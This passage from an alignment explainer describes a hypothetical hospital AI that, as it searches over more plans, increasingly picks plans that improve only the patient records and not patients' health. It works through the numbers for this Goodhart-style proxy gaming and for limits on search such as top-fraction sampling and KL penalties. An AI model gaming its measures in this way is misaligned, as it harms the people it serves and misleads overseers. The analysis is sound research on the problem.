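A search can find the exceptions much more reliably than random sampling. Suppose the benefits of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the records show each ordinary plan's benefit exactly. Exceptional plans have a true benefit of 0, but the records show 10. The AI generates plans at random and picks the one with the best predicted records.

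| Plans compared | Chance of picking an exception | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.81 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3.97 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1.79 |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | nearly 0 |

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Searching harder helps the patients up to a point, after which the AI finds plans that improve only the records. If an exceptional plan had a true benefit of −100, the best number of plans to compare would be a few thousand, and comparing 100,000 would give an average of about −5.5.

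The million-bit channel in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* had the same weakness, because 50 bits of evidence could turn one agent's distribution into the other's. Here an AI that always picks an exceptional plan differs from one that picks plans at random by only about 20 bits of KL divergence.

### Testing again and searching less

One response is to retest the latent on the plans the AI's search selects. This needs far fewer samples than random testing, because most of the selected plans may be exceptions. But somebody has to examine the patients, since the records look fine. If the AI then searches for plans that also pass the examination, researchers need another check.

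Looking for exceptions before deployment helps because the theorem about mixtures gives only a weak bound on redundancy error for rare parts of a mixture. If exceptions make up a millionth of the test cases, researchers need a total error below 0.00000001 bits to guarantee an error below 0.01 bits among the exceptions. If they make half of the test cases exceptions, a total error below 0.005 bits is enough. However, they can do this only for kinds of exception they know how to produce.

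Another reply is to limit the search. Suppose the AI ranks all possible plans by their predicted records but picks one at random from the top thousandth. No plan becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as under random choice, so the chance of an exception is at most 0.1%. The remaining uncertainty about patients' health also grows at most 1,000-fold, from about 0.00001 bits to 0.01. The average true benefit is about 3.36. This is less than the best result in the table, but it doesn't collapse as the AI considers more plans.

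The form of the limit matters. Engineers often restrict how far training can change a language model by penalising the KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence averages over outcomes, so even a small value can allow a huge increase in the probability of a rare one. With a limit of 1 bit, the hospital AI could pick exceptional plans nearly 7% of the time.

Both kinds of limit have drawbacks. An AI that could choose only from the top thousandth of ordinary plans might never find a new treatment if only one plan in a billion would lead to it. The effects of repeated choices also multiply. If the AI first picks from the top thousandth of strategies and then from the top thousandth of ways to carry one out, some combinations can become a million times as likely. The method also assumes that ordinary plans are mostly safe.

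### Weighing many latents

Wentworth argues for starting with natural latents because human values take them as inputs. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that even an alien could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree reveals something about the others. If people, trees and cars are all recoverable, an AI can recover the concepts from which people build their values.

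The values themselves don't have to be natural latents. For example, "all three of my children are safe" can't be read from any one child, but an AI that has a latent for each child's safety can combine them. If each latent is recoverable to within ε bits, then anything computed from all three is recoverable to within 3ε. These errors can add up, so a value that depends on 100 latents, each recoverable to within 0.01 bits, could be missing a whole bit.

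The AI also needs to know how much each latent matters. Suppose it has 100 hours to divide between two projects that a person values equally, and spending *a* hours on one and *b* on the other is worth √*a* + √*b* to the person. An equal split is worth 14.1. If the AI gives the first project twice its proper weight, it will split the hours 80–20, which is worth 13.4. If it leaves out the second project, it will spend all 100 hours on the first, which is worth 10.

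In this case a moderate error in the weights does little harm, which counts against the common claim that an approximate version of someone's values is almost never good enough. Leaving out something the person values is more serious, and their behaviour is a poor guide to what an AI has left out. Wentworth points out that people can value the happiness of strangers whom their choices never affect. People only need to compare the things their own actions would change, so they may never work out how much those strangers matter to them. An AI that runs a country's hospitals or power grid would affect millions of these strangers, and it couldn't learn how to weigh the strangers' interests from the person's past choices.
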